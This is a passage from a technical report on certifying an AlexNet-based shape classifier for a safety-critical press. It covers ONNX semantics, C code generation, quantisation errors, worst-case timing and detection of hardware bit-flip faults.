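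The mark in file C is ordinary metadata, so anybody can copy it into another file or leave it in place while changing the weights. A signed checksum over the whole file would tie the mark to the network that passed.

### What the format leaves open

A correct graph can still allow different behaviour on different computers. Some of this freedom is useful in a format meant for many kinds of hardware, but a team can prohibit most of it in a safety function. The right-hand column lists suggested rules for the press.

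| What ONNX allows | Possible effect on the press | Rule for file C |
|---|---|---|
| A weight can also be listed as an input, which makes its stored value only a default | The calling program replaces the Sobel filter | No weight is listed as an input |
| Weights can be in a separate file, with an optional checksum | Somebody exchanges the weights without touching file C | All weights are inside file C |
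| The dimensions of the image can stay open | Memory use and running time vary | Every dimension is a fixed number |
| A runtime can use its own version of an operator defined as a combination of simpler ones | The press computes something slightly different from the test computer | The graph uses only basic operators |
| Operators can generate random numbers | The same photograph gets different answers | No such operators |

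The second rule is practical for AlexNet. Its 60 million weights take about 240 MB at four bytes each, and a single ONNX file can hold up to 2 GB.

A more basic problem is that ONNX has no formal semantics, as Roy and colleagues point out, so there is no exact mathematical definition of what each file computes. The operator definitions are written for people. ONNX does give every operator set a version number, and the meaning of a stable operator must not change in later versions.

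Rectification, defined as max(0, x), is a simple example. The formula does not specify the result when x is "not a number", a special value that a faulty calculation can produce. A programmer might write "if x is greater than zero, return x, otherwise return zero", which turns the faulty value into a zero that looks valid. Another might write "if x is less than zero, return zero, otherwise return x", which passes the faulty value on, where a later check could detect it. Both programs fit the formula, and the architecture validator would not distinguish between them.

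Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a description can fix a network's behaviour:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions, as if numbers had unlimited precision |
| SL1 | Also the number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range, such as 127 + 1 in eight-bit integers |
| SL2 | Also the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as exp |
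| SL3 | Also the use of registers and arithmetic units and the rounding on the actual hardware |

SL stands for "semantic level" and is unrelated to SILs. Two implementations that match at SL3 give identical results. Valot and colleagues place ONNX roughly at SL0, with critical details sometimes missing. ONNX records number formats but falls short of SL1 because it does not define what happens when results are out of range.

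Matching at SL3 is demanding, so the paper proposes a tolerance instead. Let e₁ be the trained model's largest error against the correct answers on the test data, and let ε be the largest difference between the trained model's outputs and those of the installed version. The installed version's largest error is at most e₁ + ε. If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, ε can be at most 0.45.

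If no score changes by more than ε, a classifier's answer can change only for images whose two highest scores differ by 2ε or less. For example, an image with the scores 2, 0 and −1 for disc, square and triangle keeps the answer "disc" as long as ε is below 1. Valot and colleagues suggest calculating how far accuracy could fall for different values of ε. The press team should instead calculate how many dangerous errors could occur, by counting the wrong objects whose highest score is within 2ε of the score for "disc".

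Valot and colleagues tested the approach on two small networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight, and its strictest requirement allowed a difference of at most 0.008 from the trained model. Over 4,288 test samples, generated C code on an embedded processor differed by at most 0.0000007. A version with 12-bit integers differed by up to 0.02 and failed. The results are encouraging for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but neither network classifies images, and the tests don't prove a limit on the difference for other inputs. They leave that proof to future research.

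### A safety profile for ONNX

*Sionnx* (2019) reports that each ONNX operator had only a few handwritten conformance tests, and presents a tool that generates more. In 2024, a working group called SONNX ("Safe ONNX") formed within the ONNX community to define a safety-related profile, a restricted part of ONNX with exact meanings. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA, the French research organisation CEA and the University of Minho, according to *Dependable AI* by Critical Software, which is also a member. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, describes the aim as meeting industrial and safety-critical needs without diverging from the ONNX standard.

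The published work shows how such a profile could settle questions like the one about max(0, x). *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a code repository that accompanies a 2026 paper from the group, describes each operator in four stages:

1. An informal specification explains the operator in words, formulas and examples, and lists the restrictions on its inputs.
2. An abstract formal specification states the same mathematics in Why3, a system for proving programs correct.
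3. A concrete version describes a step-by-step program that works on the kind of data structures used in C, with a proof that it agrees with the abstract version.
4. Why3 produces C code from the concrete version.

The group intends the resulting code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. A second paper applies the method to whole graphs. A graph can often be calculated in several orders, so the paper gives a formal account that permits any of them, then a concrete implementation with a proof that it is deterministic and correct.

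The repository covers a limited set of operators, and its example network is a logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum and converts it to a probability. AlexNet is much larger but uses only about eight kinds of operator. The number of proofs depends mainly on how many kinds of operator a network uses, so this approach looks feasible for the press.

The profile is not ready to use, and when Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026, the group had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues instead define their verification language against an abstract interface, which can later be filled in with the exact meaning of a particular ONNX version. This keeps the language stable, but a proof about a real network still depends on somebody supplying that meaning. They also note that engineers sometimes don't record which ONNX version they used. The press team should put the version in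 the validation report next to the checksum of file C.

### NNEF and other formats

The closest rival to ONNX is the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) from Khronos, an industry consortium. Some safety research uses it. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends NNEF with an *execution model*, which describes how the calculations are distributed and run in parallel. Developers can divide a trained network among processors and trace each change while preserving the meaning of the original. This is close to what the ZHAW partitioner needs, since D and E also have to exchange data in a fixed order. Even so, the paper lists an ONNX profile for aeronautics as future work, and a working group for it had already formed.

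NNEF has changed little since then. Khronos lists version 1.0.5, from February 2022, as current, and version 2.0 is still in development. Valot and colleagues also mention TensorFlow Lite, StableHLO and OpenVINO as exchange formats, but they chose ONNX because developers use it widely, including for embedded systems. ONNX is also the practical choice for the press, provided the team writes down exactly what each operator in AlexNet does and tests the installed code against that description.

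## Turning the model into code that runs on time

Files D and E describe the network's calculations, but a processor can execute only machine instructions. To run the network, developers can use a runtime interpreter, a graph compiler or a C code generator. For an assessor, these options differ mainly in how much software has to be trusted.

| Route | What the team installs on the press | What the assessor has to trust |
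|---|---|---|
| Runtime interpreter | The model file and a general program that executes it | The interpreter, its library of operators and usually an operating system |
| Graph compiler | Machine code for this one network, often with a small runtime | The compiler's optimisations, its libraries and any runtime |
| C code generator | Machine code compiled from readable C source | The C source, which engineers can review, and the C compiler |

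### Interpreters and graph compilers

An interpreter goes through the model file node by node and calls a ready-made routine for each operator. Most deployment software works this way, according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*. The interpreter accepts any kind of network and decides at run time which part of the chip does each calculation. On the press, this flexibility mostly adds code that AlexNet never uses and decisions that nobody can review in advance.

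Doran used TensorFlow Lite as an example in 2022. He thought it might be possible to qualify its runtime, but the runtime needed Linux, which was not qualified. The operating system decides when the network gets the processor and which memory it may use, so a fault in Linux could delay an answer or overwrite a weight, however well the team had tested the runtime.

Google renamed TensorFlow Lite "LiteRT" in 2024. A related version for microcontrollers runs without an operating system and uses a fixed block of memory. This resolves the objection about Linux, but the team still has to qualify the interpreter and its operators. A team that needs an operating system can buy a small real-time one with an IEC 61508 certificate.

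A graph compiler, such as Glow or TensorFlow's XLA, analyses the whole network and translates it into code for one type of processor. This code usually runs faster, but there may be no source code that a reviewer can follow from layer to layer. TensorRT, the Nvidia converter that the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes as certified, is also a graph compiler. Such a certificate applies to particular versions and conditions of use, and the team still has to show that its own converted network gives the right answers.

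### C code that people can read

A trained classifier is only a long, fixed calculation, and C code generators make use of this. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (Urbann, Camphausen and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that writes a whole network as one function in plain C, with no other libraries. The tool was designed for speed on small robots, and on small networks its code ran up to 11.81 times as fast as code from XLA and Glow.

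Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) aimed for safety in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*. Their tool, Keras2C, reads the two files in which the training library Keras saves a network's structure and weights. It then writes C code that can run only that network and needs no operating system. Doran cited it as the more promising route because engineers can check the code with static analysis, which examines code without running it.

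Aviation researchers have since taken this route furthest. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, presented a generator designed for traceability and predictable timing. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe its current workflow:

1. A parser reads the model, for example from an ONNX file, and extracts the layers and their connections.
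2. A scheduler puts the layers in an order in which each one runs after the layers that supply its inputs.
3. The generator fills in a C template for each layer and writes the results one after another into an inference function.

The simplest code for AlexNet's first layer is six nested loops over 96 filters, 55 output rows, 55 output columns, 3 colours, 11 kernel rows and 11 kernel columns. The line inside the loops multiplies one pixel by one weight and adds the product to a sum. A reviewer can compare the six loop limits with the model file in a few minutes.

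The weights need a separate check. A generator that writes them as decimal text needs nine significant digits to preserve every 32-bit floating-point number exactly. If it prints only six, it slightly changes many weights without warning. A small program can read the weights back from the compiled file and compare them bit for bit with those in D and E.

ACETONE's developers design its output to be easy to certify, but the generator is a T3 tool and ONERA does not present it as qualified. The team would therefore have to check the code it produces, as it would check the output of the training framework. If a generator does not support an operator, adjusting the model file may not be enough. Valot and colleagues' aircraft-weight network uses an operator that none of the code generators they considered could handle, so they had to rebuild the network by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool for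 avionics software.

### What changes during translation

Even a correct translation can change the arithmetic. Compilers often *fuse* layers, combining several steps into one. If a network multiplies a filter's output by a constant, the compiler can multiply the weights by that constant in advance and remove the later multiplication. The installed weights then no longer match the model file, so the team has to switch this option off or calculate the expected new weights separately.

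Fusion could also affect the trusted shape check. The Sobel filter gives positive values for dark-to-light edges and negative values for light-to-dark edges. If a faulty compiler merged this filter with the rectification that follows in the network, the negative values would become zero and the shape check would lose half the outline. Compiling D separately from E prevents this mistake.

The order of additions can also change, causing the same kind of rounding differences that make training runs vary. Results can also differ because of *fused multiply-add*, a processor instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 in separate steps, it rounds the product 1.5129 to 1.51 and the answer is 0. With the combined instruction, the answer is 0.0029. Valot and colleagues point out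 that an optimising compiler may or may not use this instruction, and they compiled their own code with optimisation switched off.

The largest changes usually come from deliberately using less precise numbers. *Quantisation* replaces the 32-bit floating-point numbers in a network with small integers, usually of 8 or 16 bits, to save memory and time. Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, in *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, explain the usual method, which spreads the available integers evenly over the range of the original values. The step between neighbouring values is

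s = (largest value − smallest value) / (largest integer − smallest integer).

### How rounding can confirm a chipped disc

For example, the last layer of a tiny classifier has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two classes, "disc" and "reject". The object on the table is a chipped disc. The team converts the layer's weights, which range from −0.8 to 0.7, to 4-bit integers, which range from −8 to 7. The step is 1.5/15 = 0.1, so the tool divides each weight by 0.1 and rounds to the nearest integer.

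| Class | Trained weights | Original score | Integers | Score after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0.46 and 0.36 | 0.82 | 5 and 4 | 0.9 |
| Reject | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.87 | 5 and 3 | 0.8 |

The trained network rejects the object, but the converted network confirms it as a disc, so the ram can descend. The results differ because both weights for "disc" happened to round up and both for "reject" rounded down.

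With 8-bit integers, the step shrinks to about 0.006 and the scores return to 0.82 and 0.87. Rounding now moves each weight by at most half a step, or 0.003, so each score moves by at most 0.006, which is too little to reverse the gap of 0.05 between them.

This guarantee quickly becomes useless as layers get larger. AlexNet's last layer has 4,096 inputs. If they were all 1, the same reasoning would guarantee only that the error in a score is no more than about 12. The typical error would be nearer 0.1, because rounding errors mostly cancel. A strict bound for the whole network would be even looser, because errors from earlier layers pass through later ones. Teams therefore tend to measure the error on real inputs, which gives a realistic figure but doesn't guarantee a limit on the error for new inputs.

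The values that pass between layers also need a range, which depends on the photographs. Developers estimate it by running the network on a representative set, a step called calibration. If the press team calibrates with photographs without window glare, strong glare may produce values above the range, and the software will replace them with the largest integer. The calibration photographs therefore need the same review and version control as the training data.

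No fixed number of bits is safe for every network. Valot and colleagues tried several number formats on their two helicopter networks. The 16-bit integer versions of both networks passed, but only one of the 14-bit integer versions did. Both networks also passed with ordinary 16-bit floating-point numbers but failed with BF16, another 16-bit format. BF16 covers a wider range of values but has lower precision, 8 bits instead of 11.

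### Comparing the installed network with the trained one

The basic check is to save the trained network's scores for a set of photographs, run the installed code on the same photographs and compare the results. The open-source repository for ONERA's *ACETONE* includes a program for this, with examples that compare Keras and the generated C code on 1,000 inputs. dSPACE, which sells a C code generator, includes the same check, called "back-to-back testing", and claims that it establishes traceability and confidence. The claim is reasonable for the link between the code and the trained network, but not for the safety requirements, because code that matches the network also reproduces its errors.

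The comparison needs no labels, because the trained network supplies the expected scores. The press team can therefore use far more photographs than it could measure and label, including deliberately odd ones such as a black image, a completely overexposed one or random noise. The team should also include many photographs for which the two highest scores are close. Valot and colleagues warn that the ordinary test set may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation.

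The team can set the tolerance from the gap between the two highest scores, as described for the model file. It should also examine every photograph whose answer changes, because a change from "reject" to "disc" may be a new dangerous error that an average score difference would hide.

A fault can also fail to show in the final scores. If a unit should produce −2 but the installed code calculates −0.3, rectification turns both into 0 and the error disappears for that photograph. For another photograph, the code might calculate 0.5 instead of −1.2, and the error would pass to the next layer. Comparing the output of every layer reveals such a fault earlier and shows where it begins. Fused layers have no separate outputs, however, so developers usually need a special build for this comparison. They then have to repeat the comparison of final scores on the exact program they will install.

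The tests should run on the press's own processor, because a different compiler or chip can round differently. Antmicro's open-source tool Kenning automates part of this work. *VEDLIoT* (Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kenning deploys a network on the target hardware and measures its speed, memory use and quality. For classifiers, it also produces a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against reported ones. The press team could compare the matrices from before and after each conversion and count the dangerous pairs directly.

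### How late an answer can be

Because the ram stays up if no answer arrives within 200 milliseconds, a slow classifier mainly slows production. The delay is safe only if the program also discards late answers. If a confirmation for a disc arrives after the gripper has replaced it with a bracket, the ram could come down on the bracket. The team can prevent this by numbering the photographs and accepting an answer only for the current one. For the other camera, which detects hands, a late answer is dangerous in itself because the ram keeps moving while the software calculates.

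The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on a given processor. Developers can run the program many times and record the longest run, but a rare delay may not occur during the test. Pearce and colleagues found such delays when they ran several small networks a million times on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, using both TensorFlow Lite and their own C code. In TensorFlow Lite, a network with only nine connections took 0.027 milliseconds on average, but its longest run took 15.1 milliseconds, about 560 times as long.

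For a larger network, which steers a model racing car, TensorFlow Lite was about ten times as fast on average (0.096 against 0.98 milliseconds). But its longest run was slower, at 2.27 milliseconds against 1.40, and a safety engineer has to plan for the longest run.

Static timing analysis calculates an upper limit on execution time without relying on test runs. A tool reconstructs every path through the machine code, multiplies the time for each block by its maximum number of repetitions, and finds the slowest path. The tool needs a precise model of the processor and a known limit on the repetitions of every loop. In generated C code these loop limits are fixed numbers, whereas in an interpreter that accepts any network they depend on the network it loads.

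Several published results come from Patmos, a research processor designed for predictable timing. All the limits in this table are for networks that use integers or fixed-point numbers (integers with an implied decimal point).

| Source | Network | Clock speed | Calculated limit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Racing-car controller, 24,320 connections | 50 MHz | 83 ms | 3.2 s with floating-point numbers |
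| Pearce and colleagues | LeNet-5, 60,000 parameters | 50 MHz | 752 ms | 30.4 s with floating-point numbers |
| Cerioli and colleagues | Noise suppression, 3 million parameters | 80 MHz | 805 ms | 357 ms measured |

The racing car needs a steering command every 100 milliseconds, so only the fixed-point version is certain to meet the deadline. Pearce and colleagues caution that the floating-point limits are inaccurate, because it is hard to predict how long floating-point calculations take on this processor.

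The calculated limit for the noise-suppression network, which is meant for headsets rather than safety, is 2.25 times the measured time. Much of the gap probably comes from the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. The analysis could not guarantee that any data value would be in the cache when needed, so it assumed a slow memory access every time. These accesses account for more than half of the limit.

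AlexNet has a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5 and needs about 700 million multiplications per photograph. If a simple processor at 1 GHz takes ten cycles for each multiplication, it needs seven seconds to classify a photograph, far longer than the press's 200 milliseconds. The Sobel filter in file D needs only 1.1 million multiplications, or 11 milliseconds under the same assumption. The team can therefore calculate a useful upper limit on the running time of the dependable part on a simple processor, even if the rest runs on faster hardware whose timing the team can only measure. Replacing AlexNet with a much smaller network would be better still, since the press has to recognise only a few shapes.

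### Several cores

Using several processor cores shortens the calculation but complicates the analysis. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to assign layers to cores before generating the code. Each core runs its own C function, which does its work in a fixed order. When one core needs a result from another, it waits for a flag in shared memory.

They tested the method on a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with parallel branches. Four cores reduced the calculated limit by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two early convolution layers ran in full on every core. Those layers accounted for 83% of the original limit. In the part with branches, the calculated gain was 46% and the measured gain was 31%. AlexNet would need changes to benefit, such as dividing the 96 filters in its first layer into four groups of 24.

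These figures do not give a proven time limit for the hardware in the experiment, because the analysis tool had no model of that processor and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated the limits for a simpler one. They did not analyze the delays that occur when cores compete for memory, and used a safety margin to account for them. Such delays did appear on the real hardware, where loading the input became much slower with four cores. A team using this method for the press would have to justify the margin or measure the delays under the worst load it could create.

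### Why graphics processors are hard to bound

A graphics processor (GPU) could run AlexNet well within 200 milliseconds on average, but Doran explains that a firm limit on the run time is difficult to establish. The main processor sends the GPU a small program, called a kernel, to run in many parallel threads. There are generally more threads than processing elements, so schedulers inside the GPU decide which threads run when, by rules that manufacturers only partly document. The run time also depends on where the data are stored among several kinds of memory. Chip makers usually offer interfaces with runtime safety guarantees, but under non-disclosure agreements.

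To illustrate the variation, Doran timed 300 runs of a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. The calculation was the same each time, but the times were spread out, with an extreme value at the fast end. He wrote the kernel in Python, and the times included work by a compiler on the main processor that translates code while the program runs. The measuring tool also ran on the main processor, and Doran expected it to introduce inaccuracies. The experiment shows that the timing of the whole setup varies, but not how much of the variation comes from the GPU.

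A more informative test would compile the kernel in advance, fix the clock speed, read the GPU's own timer and add competing work, but it would still give the longest time observed rather than an upper limit. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, attribute the unpredictability of modern accelerators mainly to competition for memory. In their experimental processor, a central core controls access to shared memory on a schedule that a compiler calculates in advance. This is a research design, so for now the press team would have to combine a GPU with an independent timer that keeps the ram up. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say that aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators at all.

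### Fixed memory

Doran also considers dynamic memory allocation, in which a program requests memory while it runs, a safety problem. A request can fail after weeks of operation because other requests have broken the free memory into small pieces. With static allocation, developers fix the size and location of every array before the program starts, so they find out during development if the program doesn't fit in memory.

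Static allocation suits AlexNet because every layer has a fixed size. The first layer produces the largest output, 290,400 values, which take about 1.2 MB. The layers form a chain, so two buffers of this size are enough if each layer reads from one and writes to the other.

A faster method of convolution can need more memory. It copies the pixels under every kernel position into a table, which allows an efficient matrix multiplication. For AlexNet's first layer, this table has 363 × 3,025 values and takes up about 4.4 MB, compared with 0.6 MB for the photograph. ACETONE offers both plain loops and matrix methods, so the team can choose between faster code and code that uses less memory.

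AlexNet's weights take up far more space. They total 240 MB, which exceeds the 128 MB on the board that Cerioli and colleagues used, and compiling so many values into a program can be slow. The researchers' tool can instead load weights from a separate file into dynamically allocated memory, but they recommend static allocation for embedded systems. Converting the weights to 8-bit values would reduce them to 60 MB, which would fit on that board, but the team would then have to recheck every close decision.

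## Detecting hardware faults while the network runs

Installed code can match the trained network exactly and still give a different answer when the hardware fails. A *transient fault*, caused for example by a neutron from cosmic radiation, flips a stored bit or disturbs a calculation without damaging the chip. A *permanent fault*, such as an output line stuck at zero, remains until somebody replaces the part. Both are random hardware failures, and the press can detect many of them while it is running.

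### How a flipped bit reaches the answer

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 bits for its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

The damage also depends on where the flip occurs. AlexNet's first layer uses every weight at 3,025 positions, so one flipped weight can corrupt a whole map for every photograph until the program reloads the weight. A flipped pixel affects at most nine positions in each of the 96 maps, and the next photograph replaces it. A transient fault in a multiplier usually spoils one sum, while a permanent fault can spoil every sum it works on.

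Later layers remove some errors and spread others. Rectification turns a huge negative value into zero, which limits the harm. Pooling lets a huge positive value through, and the next convolution can carry it into every map. If the error ends up in the score for "disc", softmax may report a disc with nearly 100% confidence, in which case a confidence threshold would not stop the ram.

Researchers measure how often a hardware fault changes a network's answer by *fault injection*, in which they deliberately flip bits and compare the answers with and without the flips. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) injected 9,437,184 single-bit faults into the activations (the values that layers pass on) of ResNet8, a small image classifier. Faults in the highest exponent bit and faults in the earliest layers were the most likely to change the answer.

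An older study is more useful for the press because it includes AlexNet. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped one random bit per image, made 10,000 injections and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted the images that the network classified correctly without the fault and wrongly with it.

| Network | Wrong answers after a flip in a weight | Wrong answers after a flip in an activation |
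|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 1.3% |

More than 99% of the wrong answers after weight faults came from flips in the highest exponent bit. Trained weights are close to zero, so this bit is normally 0 and flipping it makes the weight enormous. Only one flip in 32 hits that bit, so AlexNet's misclassification rate of 2.2% means about 70% of the flips in that bit caused it to misclassify the image. Activations vary more, and only a quarter of AlexNet's wrong answers after activation faults came from the same bit.

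An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites several studies that found such formats more robust to random flips, but it also cites an attack that made an 8-bit network malfunction by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million.

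### What IEC 61508 asks of the hardware

IEC 61508-2, the part of the standard that covers hardware, limits the rate of dangerous failures and also looks at how many failures the system detects. Engineers usually state failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. Suppose the controller board for the press has these rates (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of failure | Rate |
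|---|---|
| Safe, such as a needless stop | 100 FIT |
| Dangerous, but detected by a check | 360 FIT |
| Dangerous and undetected | 40 FIT |

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect, here 360/400 = 90%. *Safe failure fraction* is the share of all failures that are safe or detected, here 460/500 = 92%. A failure counts as detected only if the press can reach its safe state in time.

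The 40 FIT that remain amount to 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band. But the standard also caps the SIL according to the safe failure fraction. For a complex part such as a processor, without a redundant second channel, the usual route allows SIL 1 from 60%, SIL 2 from 90% and SIL 3 from 99%. This board could therefore serve a safety function up to SIL 2. (A second route relies on failure data from the field instead.)

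The 2010 edition excludes failures that have no effect on the safety function from the calculation of the safe failure fraction. A developer therefore can't count the roughly 98% of weight flips that leave AlexNet's answer unchanged as safe failures.

Much of the research on neural networks cites the car standard ISO 26262 instead. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard's detection targets as 90%, 97% and 99% of faults for its three highest safety levels.

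Published estimates of how often bits flip differ widely. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ per nanosecond for one bit of on-chip memory. AlexNet's weights take up 1.9 billion bits, so at this rate one of them would flip every four or five days. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, assume 600 FIT per megabyte, which gives one flip in nearly ten months. If 2.2% of flips led to a wrong answer and every such answer were dangerous, the first estimate would give 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, which is too high for any SIL. The second would give 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the SIL 1 band.

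The press team therefore needs figures from the maker of its own chips. It should also choose memory with error-correcting codes, which typically correct one flipped bit in each stored word and detect two. Since the weights never change in service, the program can recompute a checksum over them between strokes. Neither measure detects faults in the arithmetic units, which need other defences.

### Lockstep processors

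In a lockstep design, two processors run the same machine code no more than two clock cycles apart. A comparator compares their outputs to the system bus and reports an error when the outputs differ, for example if one processor requests an instruction from the wrong address. The system then usually resets. Doran and Veljanovska give anti-lock brakes and networked emergency-off buttons as typical uses.

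The main expense is the second processor. The software can stay the same and takes no longer to run. However, both processors will produce the same wrong answer if they read a corrupted weight from the same memory or if the program has a bug. A disturbance to a shared power supply could also affect both at once, although running them a cycle or two apart makes identical errors less likely.

Doran and Veljanovska object to resetting a whole accelerator when one of its 128 processing elements fails. On the press, a reset is safe because the ram stays up, but frequent resets would stop production. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because duplicating a simple processor that needs seven seconds to run AlexNet doesn't make it faster, although the pair could run the small dependable part of the network. For a whole network, developers can duplicate the accelerator itself. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues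 (2020), in *HarDNN*, mention Tesla's driving computer, which had two complete chips.

### Running chosen operations twice

Doran and Veljanovska's hybrid network, from 2024, repeats individual operations instead. Only the first-layer filter that supplies the trusted shape check runs this way. Conventional software saves its state at a checkpoint and, after an error, goes back and repeats everything since then. In the hybrid network, the program goes back only one multiplication or addition, so a repeat causes very little delay:

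1. The program performs the operation twice and compares the results.
2. If they agree, it passes the result on and lowers an error counter by one, though never below zero.
3. If they differ, it raises the counter by a larger fixed amount.
4. If the counter has passed a limit, the program reports a failure. Otherwise it repeats the operation.

Suppose each error adds 100 and the limit is 150. A single error raises the counter to 100, and 100 correct operations bring it back to zero. Two errors in a row raise it to 200, and the program reports a failure. The program thus reports persistent disturbances but not isolated ones.

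The counter also misses some persistent faults. With these settings, a unit that failed once every 101 operations would never trigger a report, although it would fail more than 10,000 times in the filter's 1.1 million multiplications. The repeats would probably correct those errors, but nobody should keep using such a chip, so the press team should also log the total number of errors.

More seriously, the comparison misses a permanent fault that gives the same wrong result both times. If the lowest output bit of a multiplier is stuck at zero, 3 × 5 gives 14 twice and the comparison succeeds. To detect this, the second calculation has to use a different multiplier or a different method. Repeating the operation also doesn't detect a weight that was already wrong when the program read it.

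Doran and Veljanovska timed the whole first layer of AlexNet on a desktop computer. Their Python program took 301.91 seconds with single multiplications and 648.87 seconds with redundant ones, about 2.15 times as long. TensorFlow took 0.05 seconds. The ratio of 2.15 is more informative than the gap to TensorFlow, which reflects a slow test program that they expect to replace with programmable hardware. If only one of the layer's 96 filters runs twice, the extra multiplications amount to less than 0.2% of AlexNet's total.

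The paper reports no fault injection, so it provides no measured diagnostic coverage. An assessor would need that figure and, as the stuck multiplier shows, couldn't assume it is near 100%.

Doran and Veljanovska also acknowledge an objection to partial protection, citing Mahmoud and colleagues as concluding that protecting only some layers cannot guarantee reliable execution and that any partial benefit depends heavily on the network's architecture. The experiments in *HarDNN* are more encouraging than this summary. Mahmoud and colleagues injected faults into individual maps, up to 12,288 per map in AlexNet, and ranked the maps by how often a fault led to a wrong answer. Averaged over the networks, 30% of the maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs. For SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, duplicating enough filters to cover 90% of the errors took less than 30% extra arithmetic.

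Still, 90% is not a guarantee, and the savings varied from network to network. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* that vulnerability also depends on the image. They trained a second network to predict which inputs and layers needed protection, and reduced the computing overhead by an average of 42% compared with a fixed selection. Using this method on the press would give the team another trained network to justify.

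ZHAW replies that not every classification matters for safety, so only the part of the network that supports a safety-relevant answer has to run dependably. This narrows the claim but does not refute the objection. A fault elsewhere in AlexNet can still change the output from "reject" to "disc", and the press then depends on the shape check to keep the ram up.

### Checksums on convolutions

A checksum can verify a whole convolution with much less work than running it again. This works because convolution is linear. Applying the sum of two filters to an image gives the same values as applying each filter separately and adding the outputs.

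For example, suppose an image has the rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1). Filter A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and filter B has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). Their sum, the checksum filter, has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 1). Each filter fits into the image at four positions.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of filter A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of filter B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
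| Sum of the two outputs | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Output of the checksum filter | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

If a bit flip changes the 5 in filter A's output to 13, the sum at the top right becomes 14 but the checksum filter still gives 6, so the program detects the fault. AlexNet's first layer has 96 ordinary filters and needs one extra filter for this check.

The scheme does not detect faults in the image. If the 1 in the centre becomes 5, the sums change to 10, 10, 13 and 13, but the checksum filter reads the same faulty pixel and gives the same four numbers.

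Hari and colleagues also tested a scheme that adds a checksum for the image. The program first adds up the pixels that each filter weight will multiply. For the four weights in the example, these totals are 4, 6, 4 and 6. Multiplying them by the checksum filter's weights gives 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 26, which equals the sum of all the outputs. If the centre pixel changes after the pixels are added up, the outputs sum to 46 and the program detects the fault. If the pixel was already wrong before this step, the two results still agree and the fault goes undetected. Two errors that cancel, such as +8 and −8, also go undetected because the program checks only the sum of the outputs.

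Hari and colleagues estimated that the combined scheme would add 6% to 23% to the running time on a GPU, compared with at least 100% for full duplication. They partly modelled this range because they could not modify the closed library that performs the convolutions. The scheme with only a filter checksum was slower, although it added little arithmetic, because the GPU processes filters in blocks and a few extra filters can require a whole new block. In VGG16, the larger convolutions took 42% longer, but only 2% to 10% longer in versions with less useful filters removed.

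Hari and colleagues flipped single bits in one layer of ResNet18. The filter checksum detected every flip in the outputs and in non-zero filter values, but none in the input. The combined scheme detected flips in all three places. They also exposed GPUs to particle beams. With on-chip error correction switched off, the filter checksum missed some corrupted outputs, but the combined scheme missed none.

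All inputs and weights in these tests were set to 1, so the tests would miss a fault that made the hardware fetch the wrong pixel. The hardware would still fetch a 1, and the output would be correct. A press team should repeat the tests with real photographs and its own weights.

The checks also work only for linear operations, so they do not cover rectification or pooling. Hari and colleagues suggest duplicating those steps, which make up less than 1.4% of the computation in two of their networks. With integers, the two totals must match exactly, provided the counters are large enough. Floating-point totals can differ through rounding, so engineers have to allow a tolerance. It should be wide enough that rounding alone does not stop the press, but a wider tolerance also hides more small faults.

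### Limits on activation values

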